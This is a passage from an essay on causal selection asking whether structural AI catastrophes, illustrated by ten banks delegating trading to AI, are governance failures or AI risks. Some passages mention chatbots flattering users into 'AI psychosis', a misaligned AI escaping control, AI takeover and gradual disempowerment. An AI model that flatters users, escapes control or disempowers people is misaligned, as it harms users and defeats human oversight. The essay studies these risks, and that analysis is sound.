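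The absence of a rule is also different from somebody's failure to make one. The ten countries had no cap, but no causal test can answer the institutional questions of whether enough supervisors could feasibly have agreed on one and whether they should have.

### Driver, surveyor and car maker

Many philosophers hold that everything that causes an event is equally a cause of it. Bebb and Beebee call this view egalitarian and give the example of an email, which depends on electricity reaching the laptop as well as on the person who hits "send". John Stuart Mill thought we had no right to reserve the word "cause" for one necessary condition, and David Lewis dismissed singling out one cause as "invidious discrimination". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) says the belief in a single explanation may be the most pervasive illusion.

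Even when several factors were necessary for an event, people call one of them "the cause" and treat the rest as background conditions. This is known as causal selection. After a forest fire, for example, they blame the match rather than the dry leaves. The question is whether they have good reasons for singling out one factor.

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that people often single out as the cause the condition they could have changed. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he imagined a car that skids on a corner and overturns. The driver says the cause was taking the corner too fast, the county surveyor says it was a fault in the road, and the manufacturer says it was the car's design. Each names the condition he could have changed and draws a lesson about what to do next time, so they aren't contradicting one another. *How norms make causes* (Kronfeldner, 2014) discusses another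 of Collingwood's examples, a car that stalls on a hill because of a loose cable. The hill is also a cause, since the car would have kept going on level ground, but the cable is the one the driver can fix.

A banker whose nine rivals have all delegated can't prevent the collapse by changing anything within the bank's control, and neither can a single supervisor. In Collingwood's practical sense of the word, the collapse therefore has no cause for either of them, and they might reasonably regard it as a kind of bad weather. A company that supplied the same model to all ten banks could identify the model's design as the cause, and an international body with power over five of the countries could identify the missing cap.

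Critics have long pointed out that people name causes they can't control, such as a lightning strike, and ignore others that they can. Kronfeldner therefore argues that people single out the factors they are willing to control, rather than those they are able to control. The argument is supported by a history of cancer prevention that draws on the historians Robert Proctor and Alexander von Schwerin. After the Second World War, people widely blamed cancer on industry, and governments limited radiation and chemicals. During the 1980s, scientists found more evidence that people's cells differ in their ability to repair damage. Industrial hazards had also turned out to be numerous, hard to test for and closely tied to the comforts of modern life. Public health authorities increasingly advised people to look after their own bodies, for instance by eating fresh vegetables, and industrial emissions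 came to be treated as background conditions.

New evidence played some part in that shift, along with what people were prepared to give up. Something similar could easily happen with AI. If banks become so dependent on it that nobody would seriously consider removing it, people may treat AI as a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, and name the missing rule as the cause of a collapse, even though AI would be just as necessary to the collapse as before.

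Collingwood's *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (reprinted in 2014) recommends that people who use the word "cause" in its practical sense talk about means and ends instead. For the ten banks, that would mean asking who could have prevented the collapse and how, which is more useful than asking whether AI was "the" cause.

### The missing pens

Another account of causal selection, suggested by Hart and Honoré, is that people pick out the abnormal condition as the cause. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) developed this idea with experiments. Its central example comes from Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, even though the receptionist has repeatedly reminded the professors of the rule. One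 day, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

Each participant read the story and rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". The receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had left one, so both were but-for causes. Yet participants on average rejected the claim about the assistant, who had kept to the rules.

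Perhaps they said "caused" simply to blame the professor. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote stories in which something violates a norm but nobody deserves blame, and gave them to 3,422 people. In one, a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist also gives routine approval, and the patient recovers. In another, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery, although only the black wire is supposed to touch it. An earlier study by Knobe, which used a scale from 0 to 6, described a factory machine that broke down because nobody had oiled it. Oiling it was Lauren's job, not Jane's.

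| Story | Factor that broke the norm | Other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pens (1 to 7) | Professor: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 |
| Patient's recovery (1 to 7) | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Short circuit (1 to 7) | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |
| Unoiled machine (0 to 6) | Lauren: 3.34 | Jane: 0.37 |

The pattern also held among 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. The doctor's rating of 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, though, so participants slightly disagreed that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and disagreed more strongly about the pharmacist.

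*Two types of typicality* challenges the interpretation of the pen study, proposing that when people say someone "caused" an outcome, they usually mean something closer to "was responsible for" it. If so, the participants weren't picking out one cause from several in the philosophers' sense. The red wire is hard to explain this way, since nobody holds a wire responsible, so the view may apply only to claims about people.

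Hitchcock and Knobe think selecting the abnormal factor is useful because that factor is usually the best one to change. It makes more sense to get Lauren to oil the machine than to send Jane, because the rest of the factory relies on Jane being somewhere else. They admit that changing the abnormal factor isn't always the best remedy. Woodward adds that the rarest factor, such as lightning, may be hard to change.

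### What the experiments predict for the banks

AI and the missing cap are both necessary for the collapse, like the two people who took pens, so the experiments suggest that people will name whichever seems less normal. But "normal" can mean either common or proper. Supervisors often act too late, though doing so may breach their duty. It is still unusual for banks to hand all their trading to AI, but in the invented case this breaks no rule. Hitchcock and Knobe hold that people combine both kinds of norm into one overall judgement, but they don't say how much weight each kind gets, so their theory doesn't predict which factor people would name here.

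If we consider only how common each factor is, a formula from Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), which Woodward examines, does make a prediction. It combines how necessary a factor was with how close it came to being enough. When an outcome needs two factors and both are present, the formula reduces to:

Strength of a factor = 1 − P(factor) + P(factor) × P(other factor)

Suppose that 60% of comparable banking systems have no effective cap and that only 20% use AI without review. The strength of AI as a cause is then 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and that of the missing cap is 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the share using AI without review rises to 90%, the strength of AI falls to 0.64 and that of the missing cap rises to 0.94. These figures are invented, but Kronfeldner's history of cancer suggests the same reversal. People would name AI as the cause while it was new and poor regulation once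 AI was everywhere, even if the two collapses were identical.

The formula fits many experiments, but not all. Woodward describes one by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) in which participants watched animated balls. When an outcome required two balls to get past their barriers and both did, participants named the ball that was usually stopped as the cause. When both balls were stopped, the formula predicted that participants would again name the one that was usually stopped, but they showed no preference.

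Judgements about individual banks are harder to predict, because ten delegations are more than enough. Woodward reports that people tend to name the more normal of two factors when either would have sufficed, but the less normal one when both were needed. An experiment by Quillien and Lucas (2023) is closer to the bank case because it also involves a threshold. A player draws one ball from each of three urns, which contain one, ten and nineteen coloured balls out of twenty, and wins with at least two coloured balls. When all three draws were coloured, participants gave the highest causal rating to the ten-ball urn, rather than the one-ball urn, where a coloured draw was least likely. When the nineteen-ball urn produced a black ball, so that the player needed both other draws, they gave the highest rating to the one-ball urn. So if one of the ten banks had been reckless in some unusual way,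 people might blame it less readily when all ten had delegated than when exactly six had. This is a guess, because it extrapolates from a game in which no one broke any rules.

A bigger difference is that these experiments concern single events that have already happened, while people who argue over how to label structural AI catastrophes are mostly classifying kinds of disaster that haven't. Woodward considers it an open question whether people select causes the same way when they make general claims.

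### Replacing the AI with contractors

A substitution test can help show whether AI is incidental to the collapse. The test is to imagine that all ten banks replace their AI with cheap human contractors who trade and approve loans without review. If the collapse still follows, the harm was not specific to AI. The first section's comparison with banks that stop checking their borrowers' income was a test of this kind.

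The result depends on which features of AI the contractors share. They have to save the bank money or it won't hire them, though a gain much smaller than 3 would be enough. They also have to make the same mistakes at the same time. If ten groups of contractors judged independently, they might err in different directions, and the financial system could survive even if every bank delegated. The dangers that Breeden and Barr describe come largely from AI systems that respond alike or learned from similar data. If this similarity brings down the banks, ordinary contractors would not reproduce the collapse, and AI would be fairly specific to it.

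One can always make the banks collapse again in this test by imagining contractors who work as fast as software, cost almost nothing and think identically, but such contractors are AI in everything but name. Under Dray's useful restriction, a historian should start to doubt that something caused an event if a satisfactory substitute was available and "not at all unlikely". The test should therefore ask whether banks would really have found another way to take the same risk. They have done so without AI before, as in the 2008 crisis, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but someone has to show it for the particular collapse.

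AI may have helped cause a collapse even if a realistic substitute would have caused it anyway. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a backup waits to do it if the assassin doesn't. The victim would have died either way, but the assassin still killed him. Similarly, if the banks could have hired contractors but used AI instead, AI still made the trades that ruined them. The substitution test is therefore a poor way to tell whether AI caused a given collapse. It is better for judging whether a different policy towards AI would have helped, since the banks would have hired the contractors if only AI had been banned.

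Two terms from Woodward's work on causation apply here, specificity and proportionality. In one of the senses discussed in *Causation in Biology* (2010), a cause is specific to an effect when the relation between them is close to one cause for one effect. Asbestos is fairly specific to mesothelioma, a cancer that few other things cause, and much less so to lung cancer. Proportionality concerns how much detail to include in describing a cause. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Red" describes the cause better than "scarlet", because any other shade of red would also have made the pigeon peck. Similarly, if the contractors would have ruined the banks too, "delegation without review" describes the cause better than "delegation to AI". If only AI systems would have failed together, the description should mention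 AI.

In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward gives a medical example close to the substitution test. Malnutrition weakens a patient, who then dies of an infection that a healthy person would have survived. A coroner will probably record the infection as the cause of death. But if many other infections could have killed the patient, preventing that one might have achieved little, whereas better food would have protected against all of them. Woodward thinks there is a good case for calling malnutrition the cause, even if most people don't.

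Those who prefer the governance label can compare AI to an infection and weak regulation to malnutrition, because a financial system that can't enforce any limit on risky delegation will eventually fail because of some technology or fashion. The argument is strong if there are many such threats and one kind of regulation would handle most of them. It is weaker if AI creates a danger that rules adequate for everything else would miss, much as a new virus can kill well-fed people.

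### Rather than what?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the same event with different alternatives. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* gives the example of a driver who crashes at 50 miles per hour, where a higher speed always makes a crash more likely. We would naturally call driving at 50 a cause of the crash if the alternative were driving more slowly, but not if it were driving faster. The question of whether driving at 50 caused the crash is therefore incomplete without an alternative speed for comparison.

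The same applies to AI and to the missing cap:

| What happened | Compared with | Did it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten banks delegated to AI | All ten kept human review | Yes |
| One bank delegated to AI | That bank alone held out | No |
| Ten banks delegated to AI | Ten used contractors who were just as cheap and alike | No |
| Ten banks delegated to AI | Ten used contractors who judged independently | Perhaps |
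| There was no cap | An enforced cap of five | Yes |
| There was no cap | An enforced cap of eight, which the banks filled | No |

Someone who wants to call the collapse an AI risk will favour the first row, and someone who wants to call it a governance failure will favour the third and fifth. Either choice is justified only if the alternative it assumes was realistic. A comparison with careful human reviewers is fair only if the banks would otherwise have kept them, and a comparison with a cap of five is fair only if somebody could have enforced one. People can easily demand realism from the other side's comparison and forget it in their own. For instance, they might replace AI with the greedy contractors they would expect in practice, but replace the idle supervisors with perfect ones.

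Evidence can settle much of this, such as whether different models fail together or whether regulators have ever enforced a similar limit across borders. But two people could fill in every row identically and still choose different labels. Dray considers two historians who argue over whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Chamberlain's pledge to defend it caused the Second World War. They may agree on whether the war would have happened without the invasion or without the pledge. In Dray's view, they are trying to settle who was to blame.

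## The argument that these are failures of governance

Some people who call structural AI catastrophes governance failures are mostly assigning blame, like the historians Dray imagined. But there is also an argument for the label, which is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. The harm comes about through human choices to delegate, to compete and not to regulate.
2. Feasible institutions could have prevented it.
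3. We should classify a disaster by the failure that let it happen.
4. Other technologies have produced the same pattern.

The conclusion is that structural AI catastrophes are failures of governance and not AI risks. Premise 4 isn't strictly necessary, but it supports the rest. If governments made steamboats safe by regulating them, it is easier to believe they could do the same for AI.

This argument is a reconstruction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold premises 1 and 4 and much of premise 2, but they keep the term "AI risks". Hardly anyone states premise 3 outright, although the words "and not AI risks" depend on it.

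### Choices to delegate and compete

Premise 1 is Narayanan and Kapoor's account of systemic harms, and they describe their worry as one about "the current path of capitalism". Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which crowded workers into cities and brought exploitation and inequality. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers create it. A long chain of decisions separates a new capability from its effect on society, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene.

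Few people would deny that the ten bankers chose to delegate, but it is less clear that any of them had a choice that mattered. Once nine have delegated, the tenth can only choose between losing 7 and losing 10.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) discusses an argument that faces the same difficulty. Some sceptics say that people would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent AI could destroy them, such as automating the whole economy or giving AI control of weapons, and could stop at any of these. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since grown more worried. In the example of the ten banks, noticing isn't enough. All ten bankers can see the collapse coming and still delegate, because humanity doesn't make decisions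 as a single person would. Somebody has to be able to act for all ten, and premise 2 addresses whether anybody could.

People may also stop making some of these choices. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI systems, alone or together with people, might come to drive progress in AI, and then not every bad decision would trace directly to a person. A defender of premise 1 can answer that people chose to hand over those decisions. That is true, but a human choice explains less about the disaster the further back it is in the chain of causes.

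### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make it harder to separate AI from governance. They describe AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Their other examples are markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, which are simplified summaries of a reality too complicated to handle in full. Prices, census categories and large language models are all coarse-grainings.

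Every summary leaves something out, and some people gain from what is missing. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators, who bought and stored farmers' crops, could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt that someone was stealing from them but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical.

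Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones, as earlier social technologies did, which supports premise 4. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell says that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, don't have many specific arguments about AI's possible social consequences, and he offers the idea of a social technology as a way to say more.

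But if AI belongs to the same family as bureaucracy, some disasters will be failures of both at once. Suppose a bank supervisor uses a language model to summarise banks' reports. Statistical models perform better in common situations by performing worse in rare ones, so the model might leave out the one report that mentions something strange, and the supervisor then does nothing. Governance has failed because an AI system failed, and it would be pointless to ask which failure it really was. Farrell and Shalizi describe a real problem of this kind in the automated analysis of public comments on proposed rules, where software finds the broad patterns well but tends to miss the unusual comment that would have told officials something new.

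### What governance could feasibly have done

Anyone who calls a disaster a governance failure has to say who could have acted, what they could have done, and whether it would probably have prevented the harm. A bad outcome alone doesn't show that governance failed, just as a patient's death doesn't show that the doctor failed. They also have to show that the measure's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, given what people knew at the time.

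The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which published its conclusions about the 2008 crisis in 2011, answered most of these questions. It called the crisis avoidable and blamed "human action and inaction", not "computer models gone haywire". It said the Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, which no other body had the power to do, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital. It added that where regulators lacked authority, they could have sought it.

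The commission added that regulators often lacked political will, in an environment that constrained it. Political will is the hardest part of any feasibility standard. If an unwilling regulator counts as unable, almost nothing is a governance failure, because anyone who didn't act can plead a lack of will. But a standard that ignores political constraints makes almost everything a governance failure, since a sufficiently determined government could ban any technology. A reasonable middle course is to excuse a body only for constraints it had no power to change. Unwillingness to act is then no excuse. A law that limits a supervisor's powers does excuse the supervisor, which can't rewrite it, but not the legislature.

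Cost and knowledge matter too. Suppose that a single authority governs all ten banks but doesn't know whether the financial system is fragile. If the system is fragile, ten delegations bring it down and the banks lose 70 between them. If it is robust, they gain 30. A cap of five gives them 15 either way. When *p* is the probability that the system is fragile, the cap is better on average if

15 > 30(1 − *p*) − 70*p*

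which is true whenever *p* is above 15%. An authority with good reason to put the danger at 5% could leave the banks alone without having failed, even if they then collapsed. This counts only the banks' money, though. If depositors stood to lose another 100, the cap would be worth having once *p* was above 7.5%.

In practice, nobody could calculate *p* so neatly. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict from the technology alone. Most observers did not foresee "AI psychosis", a name for harm to users' mental health from chatbots that flatter and agree with them. Many predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that this had not happened. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, it is unfair to call it a governance failure just because nobody prevented it. Not preparing for surprises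 may still have been a failure, which is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

### Supervisors who have to act together

Ten separate supervisors are harder to judge than one authority, because none of them could have prevented the collapse alone. But five of them could have prevented it by agreeing to ban delegation, and the agreement would not have needed enforcement. With the other five banks delegating, a supervisor that lifted its ban would make its own bank the sixth to delegate and leave that bank 7 worse off. Each of the five would only need to trust the other four to keep their word.

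Such an agreement could still take years to reach, because every supervisor would prefer to stay outside it, where banks earn 3, and let five others make the sacrifice. Even so, five supervisors could have joined, left their own banks better off than in the collapse, and had no incentive to cheat afterwards. The agreement seems feasible enough to call their inaction a failure.

Other collective-action problems are harder to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the others do, so an agreement lasts only if someone can detect and punish cheats. An arms race may have this form. If the rivals were states that couldn't inspect one another's AI systems, it isn't obvious that any feasible institution could have stopped them. They may have suffered from a lack of governance even though no governing body failed.

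It therefore helps to separate several situations that people tend to put under the one label:

| Situation | Among the ten banks | Is it a governance failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | An authority over all ten never sets a cap | Yes, if it had good reason to act |
| Badly made rule | The cap is eight, or human approval becomes a formality | Yes, if a better rule was within reach |
| Captured regulator | Bankers persuade their supervisors to drop the cap | Yes, and the bankers share in it |
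| No authority able to act | The supervisors can't bind one another | Only if they could have agreed anyway or created such an authority |

Badly made rules are a danger with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, that person usually ends up approving decisions without properly checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They also criticise rules that recognise only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not fully automated. Such rules give companies little reason to try the many forms of supervision in between, such as monitoring a system and stepping in when it behaves unusually.

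Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial industry had helped to weaken the rules, and that the government had let firms choose their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor". In Japan, according to Scientific American, an independent commission concluded in 2012 that long-standing collusion between regulators and industry had set the stage for the Fukushima nuclear disaster. For AI, the evidence is more mixed. In 2025, AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasted companies' "pro-regulation" claims in 2023 with a political climate more hostile to accountability than ever. But Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in US state legislatures in 2024 alone, dozens of which passed. Legislators were therefore active, though the number of bills doesn't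 measure how much the laws will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also not very worried about races between countries. They argue that accidents with AI mostly hurt the country that allowed them, so a government has little to gain from lax safety rules. They compare AI with nuclear power, which countries did not race to build as they did nuclear weapons, and which met a backlash in many countries because people feared local accidents. They leave military AI out of this argument. The argument works well for something like a faulty diagnostic tool in a hospital, but badly for the ten banks, where a lax supervisor gains 3 for its own bank and every country loses 10 in the collapse. Losses spread around the world in much this way in the 2008 financial crisis.

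### Steamboats, cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that institutions can cope is that governments have often stopped companies' races to the bottom on safety. Their American examples include steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. In each industry, a company could save money by neglecting safety while its customers or workers, who couldn't easily judge the danger, suffered the consequences. The race ended once inspections and liability made the company bear those consequences.

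Narayanan and Kapoor see the same mechanism in self-driving cars. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and did best commercially. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of the difference. Four companies make a small sample, but taking away a licence is a clear enough way for a regulator to make a careless company lose money.

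The Flash Crash of 2010 is a close precedent for the case of the ten banks. Share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and many people think automated high-frequency trading played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

However, the curbs came after the crash, and most of these precedents followed the same order. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* describes how US road deaths grew through the twentieth century until the 1970s, when they averaged more than 50,000 a year. Better technology and pressure from safety campaigners then brought them down. Learning from disasters is tolerable when society can still learn after each one. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.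 A financial system can recover, so the ten banks might well lead to a cap of five for the next generation. Gradual disempowerment could be different, because people who have lost their influence over the state can't easily pass a law to get it back.

Structural AI catastrophes also look more like the harms of social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation handled badly. They accept that social media companies have arguably neglected safety, that TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and that regulators were slow to act. One reason they give is that it's easy to blame a plane crash on a faulty product but very hard to show that a news feed damaged a democracy. Structural harms are hard to attribute almost by definition, since no single party could have prevented them. So the industries where regulation worked best are probably a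 weaker guide to these catastrophes than social media is.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident than a reader of their essay might expect. They write that solving coordination problems and reforming rigid institutions is "much more uncertain" than getting individual users to adapt, and mention that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. They are discussing institutions that block AI's benefits, but governments would have to solve the same kind of problem to prevent structural harms. The point therefore also counts against premise 2, because a government can have the power, the knowledge and a good reason to act and still take decades.

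Experts disagree even about whether the 2008 financial crisis was a failure of governance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault* (2011), the finding that the crisis was avoidable came from the commission's Democratic majority, and its Republican members published two dissenting reports. If experts can't agree after a long official inquiry, nobody should expect agreement about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

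Together, the precedents suggest that governments could probably prevent some structural AI catastrophes, especially within one country and after a smaller disaster has revealed the danger. They are much weaker evidence that governments could prevent catastrophes caused by competition between states.

### Classifying a disaster by the failure

Even if feasible institutions could have prevented a catastrophe, we still need a reason why that should decide what we call it. The nearest thing to a defence of premise 3 is a passage by Narayanan and Kapoor about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. They hold that this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as it isn't an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online and existing defences will also work against attackers who use AI. Restricting access to dangerous materials, for instance, stops people wherever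 they got their instructions. They fear that calling bioterrorism an AI risk would draw effort away from defences that work against every attacker.

This argument rests on the sensible principle that a danger shouldn't be named after a technology if measures aimed at that technology would do little to prevent it. But the principle may not apply to bioterrorism. Swoboda and colleagues report the worry that AI could give many more people the knowledge to make a weapon. Defences designed for a handful of capable attackers might not hold against thousands, and in that case limits on what AI systems will explain could make a real difference.

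For the ten banks, the right remedy depends on the substitution test. If careless contractors would have done the same damage, supervisors needed a general limit on unreviewed delegation. If only AI systems would have failed together, supervisors needed rules written for AI, such as a requirement that banks use different models. The principle therefore doesn't support a single conclusion about all structural catastrophes. It is also about which remedies work, while premise 3 is about who failed, and a regulator can fail to apply an AI-specific remedy just as easily as a general one.

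As with the Haitian earthquake, people don't usually rename a disaster after finding that someone should have prevented it. The commission on Fukushima called the accident "manmade" and blamed the government, the regulators and the utilities. It is still a nuclear disaster, and a country deciding whether to build reactors would be foolish to leave it out of its list of nuclear risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission denied that computer models had gone haywire, but it also found that banks and credit rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgement. Bank regulators call the danger of relying on bad models "model risk", and they still hold bankers responsible for managing it.

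The terms also differ in timing, since a risk is something that may happen and a failure has already happened. A commission that looks back at a crisis has good reason to classify it by failure, because its job is to find out who could have done better. Someone planning for the next ten years has no failure to point to yet. They could speak of "the risk of a governance failure", but they would then have to say which failure they meant, and in the case of the ten banks they would have to mention AI.

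Defenders of the governance label could drop the exclusive reading of premise 3 and say only that such a disaster is a governance failure, whatever else it is. That claim is much easier to defend, but the argument would then give no reason to take structural catastrophes off a list of AI risks.

### Does every AI risk become a governance failure?

The most damaging objection to the argument is that it proves too much. Engineers can build a misaligned AI only if an employer pays for the work, an executive approves it and a government permits it, and a criminal can misuse a model only if someone has released it. If structural catastrophes count as governance failures because they depend on human choices and could feasibly be prevented by regulation, then misalignment and misuse should too, and nothing would be left in the category of AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven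 Pinker, who thought the way to deal with the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "straightforward: don't build one". By that reasoning, even a takeover by such a machine would be a governance failure.

Swoboda and colleagues find a similar weakness in what they call the argument from human frailty, which they reconstruct from critics' remarks in the press. By frailty they mean ordinary human limitations, such as recklessness, ignorance and self-interest, in organisations as well as individuals. The argument runs as follows:

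1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. We have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

This argument is about where to spend money rather than how to classify a disaster, but it starts from much the same premise as the governance argument. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty is always necessary. Their counterexample is a structural risk, in which researchers work separately and none of them shows any problematic frailty, but their results together create a serious danger.

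A defender can reply that the researchers should have collaborated, or that somebody combined their results carelessly, and that these are frailties too. Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in this. But if every counterexample turns out to involve frailty, then so does every harm from any technology, and the claim that reducing frailty reduces risk becomes trivially true. To make the claim useful, the defender has to specify which frailties to reduce, and that may require the study of takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

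They also question whether people can overcome their frailties well enough. Leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They conclude that the argument contains an important truth, because dealing with familiar human limitations would reduce many serious AI risks, but they don't think it shows that takeover scenarios deserve few resources.

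Someone who prefers the governance label could accept that every AI risk is a governance failure. This view is consistent, and a minister who wanted to know what governments should do about AI might find it useful. But the label would no longer distinguish the ten banks from a rogue AI. We would still need to divide the enormous category of governance failures, and "those involving AI" would be one obvious division.

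The alternative is to find a principled line between structural catastrophes and the rest. One candidate is malfunction. The ten banks' systems, unlike a misaligned AI, did what everyone wanted of them, so perhaps only misalignment is a risk from AI. But a technology can be dangerous without malfunctioning. The asbestos in people's roofs worked as designed, and a chatbot that explains to a criminal how to carry out a fraud may be working as designed too.

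A better distinction depends on who could have prevented the harm. One criminal could have decided not to commit the fraud, and one laboratory could have aligned its system. Suppose a laboratory's AI has a 5% chance of escaping its control. Either perfect alignment or a ban would reduce that chance to zero. If the ten banks have a 5% chance of collapse, an enforced cap would remove it, but perfect alignment would not change it because their systems are already aligned. Governance is one of several remedies for misuse and misalignment, but it may be the only one for structural catastrophes. This distinction is close to Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk, so it is not ad hoc.

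Classifying catastrophes by the remedies available today has the awkward consequence that the classification depends on the state of alignment research. If nobody knows how to align a powerful system, the only remedy may be to stop its development, and a takeover by that system would count as a failure of governance. A breakthrough in alignment research would then make the same danger an AI risk again. Asking what a single developer could do in principle, instead of what anyone can do today, avoids this problem, but people who disagree about whether alignment is possible at all will then disagree about the classification too.

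Competition can also make misalignment a structural problem. If several laboratories are racing and each cuts its safety testing to keep up, one of them may release a misaligned AI. That laboratory could have avoided causing a disaster by testing for longer. But if a rival would have released an equally dangerous system a month later, the extra testing would only have delayed the disaster by a month. Preventing it would have taken a rule that bound all the laboratories. Much of the danger from misalignment may be structural in this way.

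Still, the line does separate the clear cases, and it supports the governance argument on one point. Preventing structural catastrophes depends more on governance than preventing other AI disasters does, because no careful engineer or decent banker can do it alone. But this is a claim about what could stop these catastrophes, and AI could still be the source of the danger.

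## The argument that these are risks from AI

So far, AI has figured in the case of the ten banks as a temptation and as the thing that makes the fatal trades. The argument for the AI label claims more. It holds that AI also undermines the institutions that would otherwise keep people from giving in to such temptations:

1. AI changes incentives, so that institutions which used to cope no longer do.
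2. AI also weakens the checks that would correct the failure.
3. A category of AI risk should include whatever AI makes substantially more likely.

If all three premises are true, structural AI catastrophes are AI risks. This conclusion needs less support than the rival conclusion did, because it doesn't deny that the catastrophes are also failures of governance. This argument is also a reconstruction. Several writers defend premises 1 and 2 at length but mostly take premise 3 for granted.

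### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a less visible reason may matter more, which is that these systems have always needed people in order to work.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages as customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed governments to educate their people and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. Harmful ideologies have been limited in a similar way,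 because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.

Even a selfish government has reason to provide public services when they bring in more tax than they cost. Suppose a government collects 60 a year in taxes on its citizens' work and spends 20 on schools, courts and fair elections. If it stopped providing these services, the citizens would become less skilled and less cooperative, and their taxes would fall by half. The government would save 20 but lose 30. Now suppose AI takes over much of the work, so the citizens' taxes fall to 30 while taxes on AI companies bring in 100. Cutting the services would still save 20 but lose only 15. The government could easily afford them, with more than twice its old income, but it no longer profits from them, even though nobody has misused AI and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. With these invented figures, the financial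 incentive disappears when the citizens' taxes drop below 40.

The nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a state can buy the loyalty of its elites and army, and that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. But political scientists dispute how strong this effect is, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work or fight. A defender of premise 1 can reply that pensioners live among millions of people whose work the state still needs. That may be right, but nobody has seen a state that needs hardly anyone, so the evidence about how one would behave is indirect.

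Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over their roles to AI for much the same reason as the bankers did. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay social contributions and obey safety rules when they hire people, but they face few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Expectations may speed up the handover. A student who expects AI to do translation in ten years has little reason to spend five of them training as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI.

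### When the checks fail too

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that we could rely on governments to regulate companies that neglect people, or on voters to replace governments that do. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, and that influence can be harmful as easily as helpful. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and governments that compete over AI have a reason to go along with them.

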